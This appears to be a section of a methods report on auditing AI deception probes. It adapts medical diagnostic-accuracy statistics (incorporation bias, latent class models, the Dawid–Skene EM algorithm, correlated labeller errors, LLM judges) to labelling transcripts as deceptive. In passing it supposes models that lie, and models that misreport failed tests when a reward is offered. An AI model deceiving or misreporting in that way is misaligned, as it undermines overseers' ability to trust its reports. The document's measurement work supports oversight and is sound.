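A panel that sees the index test's result may give it too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. The usual protection is blinding, or withholding the result from the panel. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 53 panel studies that gave information on blinding, and in 21 of them the panel had seen all the available data.

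A consensus rule can have the same flaw even when no one is influenced. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compares two tests for respiratory viruses. The researchers ran a third test on samples where the first two disagreed. They then judged both original tests against the result that two of the three supported, so each original test helped determine its own reference.

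In an audit, incorporation bias could arise if labellers saw the probe's score, or if an auditor sent only high-scoring transcripts for a second opinion and then updated those transcripts' labels. The FDA considers a comparison invalid if the new test's result determines which cases get further testing as part of the reference.

A panel blinded to the index test's result may misclassify patients whom the result would have helped it identify. Two studies in Bertens and colleagues' review dealt with this by asking the panel for one diagnosis before it saw the result and another after. An audit panel could likewise label examples before and after seeing a probe's score. The auditor would evaluate the probe against the first set of labels, and the changes between the two sets would show how much the score had swayed the panel.

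### STARD and QUADAS

Medicine has a checklist for reporting diagnostic studies, called STARD, and a tool for judging the finished studies, called QUADAS. Under STARD, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it. They should also state whether the people applying it knew the results of the index test (the test being evaluated), say how they handled inconclusive cases, and include a table comparing the two sets of results.

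When a new test gives some inconclusive results, the FDA suggests calculating its accuracy twice, once counting those results as positive and once as negative. An auditor could do the same with transcripts that labellers mark "unclear", to show readers how much the probe's score depends on them.

The current version, QUADAS-2, asks reviewers to judge the risk of bias in four areas: how the study selected patients, how it ran the index test, how it applied the reference standard, and whether all patients received the same reference standard within a suitable time. Reviewers also judge whether the patients, the test and the target condition match their question. A deception study could have a low risk of bias but fail this second check, for example if its labels were accurate but recorded only whether statements were false.

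Neither tool guarantees good practice. Of the 81 studies Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 67 reported key details about the reference standard incompletely, and reporting did not improve after guidelines appeared. *Abdominal Ultrasound and Its Diagnostic Accuracy in Diagnosing Acute Appendicitis* concludes from QUADAS-2 that all its studies had a low risk of bias, but its table rates two of them as high-risk for the reference standard and two others for patient selection.

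### Retinal images and skin conditions

Better labels can change which AI system appears to improve, and by how much. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Working alone, the specialists had identified only 74 to 82 percent of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. Taking the majority vote of their first grades raised this to 88 percent.

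The researchers scored three versions of their model against both sets of labels and reported these AUROCs for moderate or worse disease.

| Reference labels | Original model | Original model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Two of the three scores fell when the consensus labels replaced the vote, though all three should have risen if the vote's mistakes had been random. Discussion mostly moved images to a more severe grade, so it probably added subtle cases that the voters and the weaker models had both missed. The improvement from the first model to the last was 0.034 measured against the vote and 0.044 measured against the consensus.

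Some of the larger improvement may not be real, because Krause and colleagues also tuned their model on images graded by the same consensus procedure. The final version may therefore have learned some of the panel's conventions. The specialists refined the boundaries between grades as they talked, and another panel might have drawn them differently.

Discussion worked well here partly because the specialists could point to a missed feature in the image. Skin conditions can be harder to settle from photographs, and dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* that reducing several such lists to a single label makes a classifier look better than it is. They instead use the lists to generate many plausible sets of probabilities for each patient's condition, score the classifier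 against each set, and average the results.

A simplified case shows why the scores change. Suppose the experts' lists imply a 55 percent chance of eczema and a 45 percent chance of psoriasis. A classifier that answers "eczema" scores 1 against the single label "eczema", but 0.55 when the score is averaged over the plausible diagnoses. A classifier that answers "psoriasis" scores 0 and 0.45, respectively. Using the single label therefore inflates the score of any classifier that usually matches the experts' top choice.

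Even a lenient score can hide this uncertainty. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) uses the same dermatology data and reports that the three conditions the classifier rated most likely included the experts' top choice in 72.6 percent of cases. That figure does not separate mistakes in the remaining cases from reasonable answers that the experts had ranked lower.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that if the right answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, another expert will match the chosen label about half the time, the same rate as a coin flip. A low score on disputed transcripts is therefore weak evidence against a probe, and a test set of mostly such transcripts cannot separate good probes from bad ones.

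### How far the comparison holds

Doctors can often check a panel's opinion against other evidence. A tumour may grow, or a surgeon may remove tissue for a pathologist to examine. About a quarter of the studies Bertens and colleagues reviewed gave the panel information from later follow-up. Such evidence can correct a panel that is unanimous but wrong. It is still imperfect, as the disagreements over breast biopsies show, and Lim and colleagues note that doctors take tissue only when they already strongly suspect cancer.

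For deception, the nearest equivalents are logs of what the model did and, for model organisms, records of what researchers trained them to hide. These records can show that a statement was false, but not that the model meant to mislead. An honest mistake and a successful lie may produce the same log, and later events may not reveal which one occurred.

Psychiatric diagnosis is therefore a closer comparison than cancer diagnosis. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) explains that most mental health problems lack a reliable biological marker. Since the early 1980s, psychiatrists have instead used "best-estimate" diagnosis, in which experts review interviews, medical records and relatives' accounts. A variant called LEAD (Longitudinal Expert All Data) also follows the patient over time, since one interview may fall on an unusual day. An audit panel could similarly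 review a model's reasoning, its tool logs and its answers to the same question in other settings.

Unlike psychiatrists, auditors can run a model again from the same starting point, change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the false statement disappears. If a model misreports a failed test whenever the user offers a reward for success, but reports it accurately otherwise, that pattern is better evidence of a motive than any single transcript.

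Psychiatry also gives reasons for caution. The DSM-5 trials found that psychiatrists' agreement on some common diagnoses remains low even with shared criteria. Eijsbroek and colleagues' guideline contains 20 reporting standards for best-estimate methods, including whether the experts saw the measure under test and how they settled disagreements. When they applied it to 30 recent articles, the articles failed to report a third of the standards on average. Most omitted how well the experts agreed, and most did not discuss how valid the final diagnosis was.

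The comparison also has a limit that more evidence may not remove. A psychiatrist can assume that a patient has beliefs and intentions, and tries to find out what they are. But if a model has learned to answer falsely whenever a certain cue appears, a panel could read every log and rerun every conversation and still disagree about whether the model intended anything.

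## Estimating labellers' errors without knowing the truth

Rogan and Gladen's formula for prevalence works only if the auditor knows the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Measuring those rates directly requires transcripts whose true class is certain, and these are scarce for deception. A latent class model instead estimates the rates from the labels alone, treating the true class as an unobserved, or latent, variable. When several people label the same transcripts, their agreement depends on how often each of them errs and on how common deception is, so the auditor can use the agreement to estimate their error rates.

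Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a general method for estimating errors in patient records without knowing the truth, since clinicians may record the same fact differently. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers give them to two populations.

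### The two-class model

The model assumes that every transcript is either deceptive or honest, and that a labeller's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* are the same for all transcripts in a class. With three labellers and a prevalence of π, the probability of a particular set of labels is

P(labels) = π × A₁A₂A₃ + (1 − π) × B₁B₂B₃

The first product applies if the transcript is deceptive, and each A is *s* if that labeller flags the transcript and 1 − *s* if not. The second product applies if the transcript is honest, and each B is 1 − *c* if that labeller flags it and *c* if not. The likelihood is this probability multiplied across all the transcripts. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error rates that maximise it.

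Multiplying the three terms is correct only if the labellers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is fixed, one labeller's mistake does not change the probability that another labeller makes one. Labellers who tend to mislabel the same examples violate this assumption, and the estimates can then be badly wrong.

A later calculation shows that the running example has too few deceptive transcripts for this method. So suppose the auditor adds scenarios that encourage deception until 200 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. Three people label every transcript. Their sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95 for labeller 1, 0.80 and 0.90 for labeller 2, and 0.70 and 0.95 for labeller 3. The probability that all three flag a transcript is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.101, so we expect about 101 such transcripts. The table gives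 the expected counts for all eight patterns of labels.

| Flagged by | Transcripts | Of which deceptive | Posterior probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 101 | 100.8 | 0.998 |
| 1 and 2 | 47 | 43.2 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 3 | 27 | 25.2 | 0.93 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 11.2 | 0.75 |
| 1 only | 45 | 10.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 only | 77 | 4.8 | 0.06 |
| 3 only | 37 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Nobody | 651 | 1.2 | 0.002 |

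The auditor sees only how many transcripts have each pattern. The fitted model gives the posterior probability, which is the chance that a transcript with a given pattern is deceptive.

### One round of the EM algorithm

Dawid and Skene's method, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, starts with a guess and alternates between two calculations. One estimates the labellers' error rates by counting their errors against the current estimates of the true classes. The other uses those error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate each transcript's probability of being deceptive.

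A majority vote is a convenient first guess at the true labels. At least two of the three labellers flagged 190 of the transcripts, so the initial prevalence estimate is 0.19. Labeller 1 flagged 175 of those 190, which gives a sensitivity of 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.86 for labeller 2 and 0.75 for labeller 3. All three sensitivities are too high because each labeller helped to decide the vote.

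In the expectation step, the auditor uses these guesses to calculate the probability that a transcript with each pattern of labels is deceptive. For example, only labeller 1 flagged 45 of the transcripts. The chance that a transcript is deceptive and gets these labels is about 0.19 × 0.92 × 0.14 × 0.25, or 0.0061. The chance that it is honest and gets them is about 0.81 × 0.056 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.0388. The probability of deception is therefore 0.0061/(0.0061 + 0.0388), or about 0.14. All 45 were counted as honest under the vote, but the auditor now counts about six as deceptive.

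In the maximisation step, the auditor recalculates the prevalence and error rates from these fractional counts. The three sensitivities fall to 0.91, 0.83 and 0.73. Further rounds bring them to the true values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It can still stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the estimates raises the likelihood but a different set of estimates would give a higher one, so an auditor should run it from several starting points.

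The correction to the majority vote can be large in real data. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Judged against the majority vote, the radiologists missed 15, 25 and 16 percent of cases. Under the latent class model, these estimates rose to 24, 36 and 25 percent, and the estimated prevalence rose from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

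### Counting the unknowns

The model can recover the error rates only if the labels supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three labellers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of items with each pattern must add up to 1, so only seven of the shares can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities.

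| Labellers | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With three labellers, the model can usually match the observed frequencies perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold. With four, there are six more independent frequencies than model parameters, so the auditor can test the fit.

With two labellers and one population, the auditor has two fewer free frequencies than unknowns. Hui and Walter add a second population. The two populations supply six free frequencies, and if each labeller's error rates are the same in both populations, there are only six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, because otherwise the second population has the same expected frequencies as the first.

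They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated prevalences of 2.7 percent in the school district and 71.7 percent in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4 percent for Mantoux and 3.1 percent for Tine. The miss rates were similar, at 3.0 and 3.3 percent, among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture. Those patients came from the same sanatorium study, however, so the comparison does not show that the tests work as well in schools.

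An auditor with only two labellers could likewise use one set of scenarios where deception is common and another where it is rare, but would need evidence that the labellers' error rates are the same in both sets.

The equations have a second solution, in which the two classes are swapped. In the example, the labels fit equally well if 80 percent of transcripts are deceptive and labeller 1 has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.10. The auditor therefore has to assume that the labellers are better than chance, meaning that each one's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) requires this of more than half the labellers. Under either assumption, a labeller who guesses doesn't help, because guesses are unrelated to anyone else's labels. A panel of three with one guesser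 therefore provides no more information than a panel of two.

### The worked example in closed form

Jaffe and colleagues also show that the auditor can solve for the unknowns directly, without EM. The calculation starts from the covariance between each pair of labellers' flags. Labellers 1 and 2 both flag 148 of the 1,000 transcripts. They flag 22 and 24 percent overall, so if their flags were independent, they would both flag 5.28 percent of the transcripts. Their covariance is therefore 0.148 − 0.0528 = 0.0952. The covariance is 0.0884 for labellers 1 and 3 and 0.0728 for labellers 2 and 3.

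Let J stand for a labeller's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect labeller. Under conditional independence, the labellers' flags go together only because they are all related to the true class, and

covariance of labellers 1 and 2 = π(1 − π) × J₁J₂

The auditor also needs the third central moment. For each transcript, subtract each labeller's average from that labeller's label (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise), multiply the three results together, and average over all transcripts. Here this comes to 0.0371, and in the model it equals

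π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J₁J₂J₃

The solution takes five steps:

1. Multiply the two covariances that involve labeller 1 and divide by the third: 0.0952 × 0.0884 / 0.0728 = 0.1156. J₂ and J₃ cancel, which leaves π(1 − π)J₁². Its square root is 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.28 for labeller 2 and 0.26 for labeller 3.
2. Divide the third moment by the product of these numbers: 0.0371 / (0.34 × 0.28 × 0.26) = 1.5. All the J's cancel, so the result depends only on the prevalence.
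3. Solve for the prevalence: 1 − 2π = 1.5 / √(4 + 1.5²) = 0.6, so π is 0.20.
4. Find J₁, which is 0.34 / √(0.20 × 0.80), or 0.85.
5. Separate the two error rates. Labeller 1 flags 22 percent of transcripts, and this share equals the false positive rate plus πJ₁, or 0.17. The false positive rate is therefore 0.05, the specificity is 0.95, and the sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.85, or 0.90.

These estimates exactly match the rates that generated the labels, but only because the example uses expected counts. Real counts vary by chance. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts, 200 of them deceptive, the standard error of labeller 1's estimated sensitivity is about 0.035. With 20 deceptive transcripts, as in the original running example, it would be about 0.22, by the usual large-sample approximation, and a 95 percent interval around 0.90 would run from below 0.5 to above 1.

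Labeller 1's sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely at low prevalence because the estimate depends mostly on the transcripts that both other labellers flag. The enriched sample has 116 of these, and 112 are deceptive. At 2 percent prevalence there would be only about 16, including five honest ones, and the model would have to estimate the number of honest ones from other counts that are just as small. To match the enriched sample's precision at 2 percent prevalence, all three labellers would have to label about 40,000 transcripts.

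The radiologists' data fall between these cases, with about 91 affected men. Walter and Irwig published standard errors of 0.11 to 0.17 for the three miss rates. These seem too large, since recalculating them from the eight counts gives about 0.07 for each. Even with a standard error of 0.07, a miss rate of 25 percent is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

### Scoring a probe with posterior probabilities

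Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. Its sensitivity appears to be 0.86 when scored against the majority vote in the enriched sample, because about 10 of the 190 transcripts that most labellers called deceptive are honest.

Posterior probabilities contain more information than the vote, but they leave out the probe's flag, which is itself evidence of deception. As a result, adding up the posteriors of the transcripts the probe flags and dividing by the total for all transcripts gives about 0.80, a worse estimate than the vote's. For example, the probe flags about 11 of the 45 transcripts that only labeller 1 flagged. Nearly 10 of these are deceptive, but the method counts each of the 11 as only 0.24 of a deceptive transcript.

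The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing groups of transcripts that have the same pattern of labels. Within each group,

probe's flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × posterior

where J is now the probe's own. The probe should flag 25 percent of the group with a posterior of 0.24 and 83 percent of the group with a posterior of 0.92. The auditor fits a straight line through all eight groups, giving larger groups more weight. Its height at a posterior of 1 is the probe's sensitivity, 0.90, and its height at 0 is the false positive rate, 0.05. Repeating this at several thresholds traces the curve from which AUROC comes.

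*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses posteriors to combine LLM verifiers, which are models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. It scores each possible combination by how well its verdicts match the posteriors, giving the least weight to answers whose posterior is near 0.5. The combinations use the same verifier scores that the posteriors come from, so they largely avoid the error that affects a separate probe. FUSE needs no labelled answers, but it typically matched or beat methods that use some. The weighting that Jaffe and colleagues derived for fully independent labellers did worse than a plain average of the verifiers in seven of ten settings. Lee and colleagues attribute this to related errors among the verifiers.

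The model may also improve the labels, though not always. In the worked example, labelling a transcript deceptive when its posterior is above 0.5 gives the same labels as majority voting. Majority voting does worse when labellers differ more in quality. According to tutorial slides from EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Dawid and Skene's model labelled about 93 percent of one crowdsourced dataset correctly, three percentage points more than majority voting.

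### Entering the probe as a labeller

The auditor could instead add the probe to the model as a fourth labeller. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) recommends treating classifiers this way, like diagnostic tests with no gold standard. The model then estimates the probe's sensitivity and specificity along with the other labellers'. Because the posteriors now depend on the probe's flags, the simple weighted count also gives the right answer. A probe can also serve as the third labeller when an audit has only two, which would save a good deal of human reading.

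Including the probe risks incorporation bias, because the probe then helps determine which transcripts count as deceptive. This does no harm if the probe's errors are unrelated to the labellers'. But a probe fitted to labeller 1's labels probably repeats some of labeller 1's mistakes, and the model counts the extra agreement as evidence that both are accurate. If the probe is left out, the labellers' errors must still be independent of each other, but the probe can't alter the estimates for the labellers. An auditor who includes the probe should fit it to labels from somebody outside the panel, and report the labellers' error rates with and without it.

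### Adding prior information

When there are more unknowns than free frequencies, or too few positives, researchers can add what they already know about the labellers. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal did this in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (1995), which studied an intestinal worm infection among 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. Stool examination was positive for 25 percent of the refugees and a blood test for 77 percent. Two tests in one population give five unknowns but only three free frequencies, so the researchers could not explain the gap from the data alone.

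The researchers asked a panel of experts for a plausible range for each error rate and converted the ranges into beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The two parameters of a beta distribution act like counts from an earlier trial. The experts thought that stool examination had a specificity between 90 and 100 percent, which the researchers converted into a distribution with parameters 71.25 and 3.75. This distribution carries about as much information as testing 75 uninfected people and getting about 71 correct results.

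Combining these priors with the data gave an estimated prevalence of 76 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 52 to 91 percent. Stool examination found only about 31 percent of infections. The range for the blood test's specificity was 31 to 96 percent before the data and 36 to 95 percent after. It barely changed because specificity depends on uninfected people, and only about 39 of the refugees were uninfected.

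An audit for a rare behaviour has the opposite problem, because the data provide little information about sensitivity. Suppose a labeller caught 18 of 20 known lies told by model organisms, and the auditor turns this into a prior with parameters 18 and 2. That prior has as much weight as the 20 deceptive transcripts in the running example would have if the auditor knew which ones they were. The accuracy of the estimated sensitivity would then depend heavily on whether lies by model organisms are as easy to catch as the lies in the audit.

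The auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with different priors. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, did this for LLM judges' rankings of language models. As they weakened the assumption that the judges were good, the rankings remained stable on some benchmarks, including one of difficult science questions, but not on one of olympiad mathematics problems.

They also prove that ranking models needs much less information than measuring them. With yes-or-no scores and unlimited data, one judge is enough to rank models correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. An auditor who wanted to know only which of several models deceives most often could then compare the share flagged for each model. This guarantee does not extend to scores with three or more levels.

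### Two recent medical studies

*Evaluation of Kato-Katz and multiplex quantitative polymerase chain reaction performance* (Rotejanaprasert, Chuaicharoen and colleagues, 2023) used a latent class model to compare two tests for parasitic worms in 567 stool samples from three Thai provinces. In the two provinces where about 20 percent of people had a liver fluke, the genetic test had an estimated sensitivity of 89 to 94 percent, compared with 60 to 73 percent for looking for eggs under a microscope. Where only 1 to 4 percent of people had a parasite, the sensitivity estimates were very uncertain, as the calculation for 20 deceptive transcripts would suggest.

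The study reports separate sensitivities for each province, so it seems not to have used Hui and Walter's assumption of equal error rates. Without that assumption, there would be more unknowns than free frequencies, and the study's flat priors add almost no information. Its estimates at 20 percent prevalence may therefore be less reliable than they look.

*Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* (Ngwewondo, Mbah and colleagues, September 2026) reports the standard three tests on 143 women in Cameroon for a disease caused by parasite eggs in the genital tract: a PCR test for the parasite's DNA, a check for its eggs in urine, and a check for visible lesions. The model, fitted with EM, gave these estimates.

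| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | 100% | 95.2% |
| Urine microscopy | 29.1% | 83.3% |
| Examination for lesions | 38.3% | 83.3% |

These figures do not fit the rest of the paper. PCR was positive in 73.4 percent of the women. If it detected every case and gave a few false positives, the prevalence must be slightly lower, about 72 percent. Ngwewondo and colleagues report a prevalence higher than the PCR rate, and calculate their confidence intervals as if 130 of the 143 women, or 91 percent, had the disease. Auditors can check their own results the same way, because a properly fitted model reproduces each labeller's share of positives.

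### LLM judges

The cheapest way to get more labels is to ask the same LLM judge several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested whether these repeats can be treated as separate labellers. They used three kinds of prompt to ask seven open-weight models, ten times per item, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. This produced 52,500 judgements. They could check their estimates against human labels, which the items already had.

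The repeats were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item by the same judge, given the true class, then N ratings are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the balanced half of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. With ρ at 0.8, even unlimited repeats would be worth only 1.25.

An ordinary latent class model treats a judge as almost never wrong if it gives the same verdict ten times. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge model, prompt and dataset. Its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

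Zhang and Martinez replace it with a beta-binomial model. Each item gets its own acceptance rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on the item's true class, and ρ measures how much these rates vary within a class. Because ρ is an extra unknown, the judge must rate each item at least five times, compared with three for the ordinary model. On the balanced items, the new 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the right value in about 90 percent of settings. But they were on average 53 percentage points wide, so the main benefit of the better model was to show how little information the repeated ratings provided. In simulations with ten ratings per item and ρ at 0.75, the model still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.10.

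The results also depended strongly on J. When J was above 0.8, the posteriors ranked items with an average AUROC of 0.96, and when it was below 0.2, the ranking was no better than guessing. Revealing the true labels of 10 percent of the items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12 to 3 percentage points in settings where the judge was better than chance. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers picked those items so that their mix of right and wrong answers matched the full sample. Revealing the labels did not improve the ranking of the remaining items.

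Ratings from different judges should give more information than repeated ratings from one judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines the ratings of several LLM judges and treats quality as a continuous scale rather than two classes. Each judge has a set of thresholds, which allow for harsh or lenient marking, and a sensitivity parameter, which measures how closely its ratings follow quality. Judges with higher sensitivity get more weight. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores of five judges and human rankings, on all the items and on random samples of 50.

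| Dataset | Items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translation | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

Dawid and Skene's model lost most or all of its advantage over the plain average when there were only 50 items. Ahn attributes this to the model having too many numbers to estimate. On a five-point scale, it needs 20 error rates for each judge, whereas AGORA needs five parameters. The comparison may be a little unfair to Dawid and Skene's model, because Ahn stopped its EM algorithm after ten rounds.

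When judges label deception yes or no, AGORA uses as many numbers per judge as the other model, two, so it loses its advantage of being simpler. It could still help an auditor whose judges rate deceptiveness from 1 to 5. But it outputs a ranking, so the auditor would have to choose a cut-off before estimating how many transcripts are deceptive or how many of the deceptive ones a probe catches.

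## When latent class estimates go wrong

A latent class model can mislead an auditor in two ways. Labellers may share mistakes, which violates the assumption of conditional independence, or the model's two classes may not correspond to "deceptive" and "honest". The fitted model often shows no sign of either problem.

### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes make the labellers who share them look more accurate than they are, and can make an independent labeller look worse.

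In the worked example, the covariance was 0.0952 for labellers 1 and 2, 0.0884 for labellers 1 and 3, and 0.0728 for labellers 2 and 3. Suppose labellers 2 and 3 keep the same error rates but share enough mistakes to raise their covariance to 0.10. Labeller 1's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is then

J₁ = √(0.0952 × 0.0884 / 0.10) / √[π(1 − π)]

If the auditor already knows that prevalence is 20 percent, J₁ falls from 0.85 to 0.73, while J₂ rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and J₃ rises from 0.65 to 0.76. Labeller 1, the best of the three and the only independent one, now ranks last.

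If the auditor also has to estimate prevalence, the result depends on which mistakes the two labellers share. Suppose they share false alarms, so that both flag the same 31 or so of the 800 honest transcripts, instead of the 4 expected if their errors were independent. The model then gives these estimates.

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 26% |
| Labeller 1: sensitivity, specificity | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.95 |
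| Labeller 2: sensitivity, specificity | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Labeller 3: sensitivity, specificity | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.999 |

Labellers 2 and 3 flag 41 transcripts that labeller 1 does not. The latent class model gives each of these a 99.9 percent chance of being deceptive, but only 11 are. No test of fit could expose this error, because the model exactly reproduces the counts for all eight combinations of labels. If the labellers share misses instead of false alarms, the estimated prevalence falls to about 15 percent, and labeller 1 still ranks last.

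### Evidence from hearing tests

Researchers who need a latent class model rarely know the truth, but Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, had data from 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was known. They fitted the model without using the true status, then compared the results with it.

| | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity | Estimated specificity | True specificity |
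|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Test 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Test 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The tests are poor, with true J's between 0.21 and 0.27, but the model estimated J's between 0.59 and 0.71. It also estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54 percent, when it was 42 percent. For each of the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests, the model estimated a 99 percent chance of impairment, but only 63 percent of them were impaired. Pepe and Janes confirmed that the tests' errors were positively related, which they could do only because they knew who was impaired.

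### Modelling the dependence

One remedy is to add a covariance to the model for each pair of labellers suspected of sharing mistakes. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, credits this approach to Vacek (1985) and to later work by Torrance-Rynard and Walter. For labellers 2 and 3 in the example,

P(both flag | honest) = 0.10 × 0.05 + γ

where γ is 0 under independence and 0.034 with the shared false alarms. Each pair can have one such term for honest transcripts and another for deceptive ones. Three labellers already use up all seven free frequencies, so there is no room for even one term. Four labellers have 15 free frequencies, but a model with every pairwise term has 21 unknowns. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which labellers are likely to err together. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health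 records* made this kind of choice for four algorithms that search patient records. One version of its model allowed the algorithm based on diagnostic codes to share errors with two of the others.

Random-effects models instead assume that some examples are harder than others. Each example gets a hidden number *u*, drawn from a normal distribution, which raises or lowers several labellers' chances of flagging it together:

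P(flag | class, u) = Φ(a + σu)

Here Φ converts any number into a probability, *a* depends on the labeller and the class, and σ measures how strongly the labellers' errors are linked. Once the class and *u* are fixed, the errors are independent again. The model adds only one unknown, but it assumes that the same kind of difficulty affects every labeller in the group.

Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, compared three latent class models of tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Each of 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon had five results: a culture, a PCR test and three tests that detect the bacterium's antigens. The first model assumed that the tests' errors were independent, the second included a random effect common to all five tests, and the third included a random effect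 for the antigen tests alone.

All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The independent model predicted 34, the common effect model 42 and the antigen effect model 40. Every measure of fit rejected independence. The antigen effect model fitted best, and its σ was 1.6, a strong link. With that σ, a test that catches 97.5 percent of infections overall would catch only about 69 percent of those that are two standard deviations harder to detect than average.

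Under the best model, culture had a sensitivity of 82 percent, and two of the antigen tests were above 97 percent on both sensitivity and specificity. But the measures of fit conflicted for this model too. It narrowly passed the overall fit tests, while two pairs of diagnostic tests still showed unexplained dependence. In a conference abstract on the same data, printed in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017), the team warns that different assumptions about dependence can produce inconsistent accuracy estimates.

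Rare patterns make these checks harder. Only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred, and 84 percent of patients were negative on every test. In simulations of such data, standard tests of fit rejected a correct model between 0.2 and 11.6 percent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 percent. Asselineau and colleagues therefore generated 500 artificial datasets from each fitted model and compared the real data with them. An audit in which few transcripts are deceptive would need the same precaution.

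Even a sound test of fit may not identify the right model. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined several ways of modelling dependence. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the accuracy estimates depended on the dependence structure, but it was nearly impossible to tell competing structures apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that telling them apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests. In the worked example, a model with 200 deceptive transcripts and two labellers who share false alarms fits the eight counts as well as a model with 256 deceptive transcripts and three independent labellers. Larger panels supply more counts, but rival models can still predict nearly the same ones.

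Checking some examples against the truth helps far more. According to the same summary, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. In the worked example, an auditor who could establish the truth about the 41 transcripts that only labellers 2 and 3 flagged would find that about 30 were honest.

### Why LLM judges make the same mistakes

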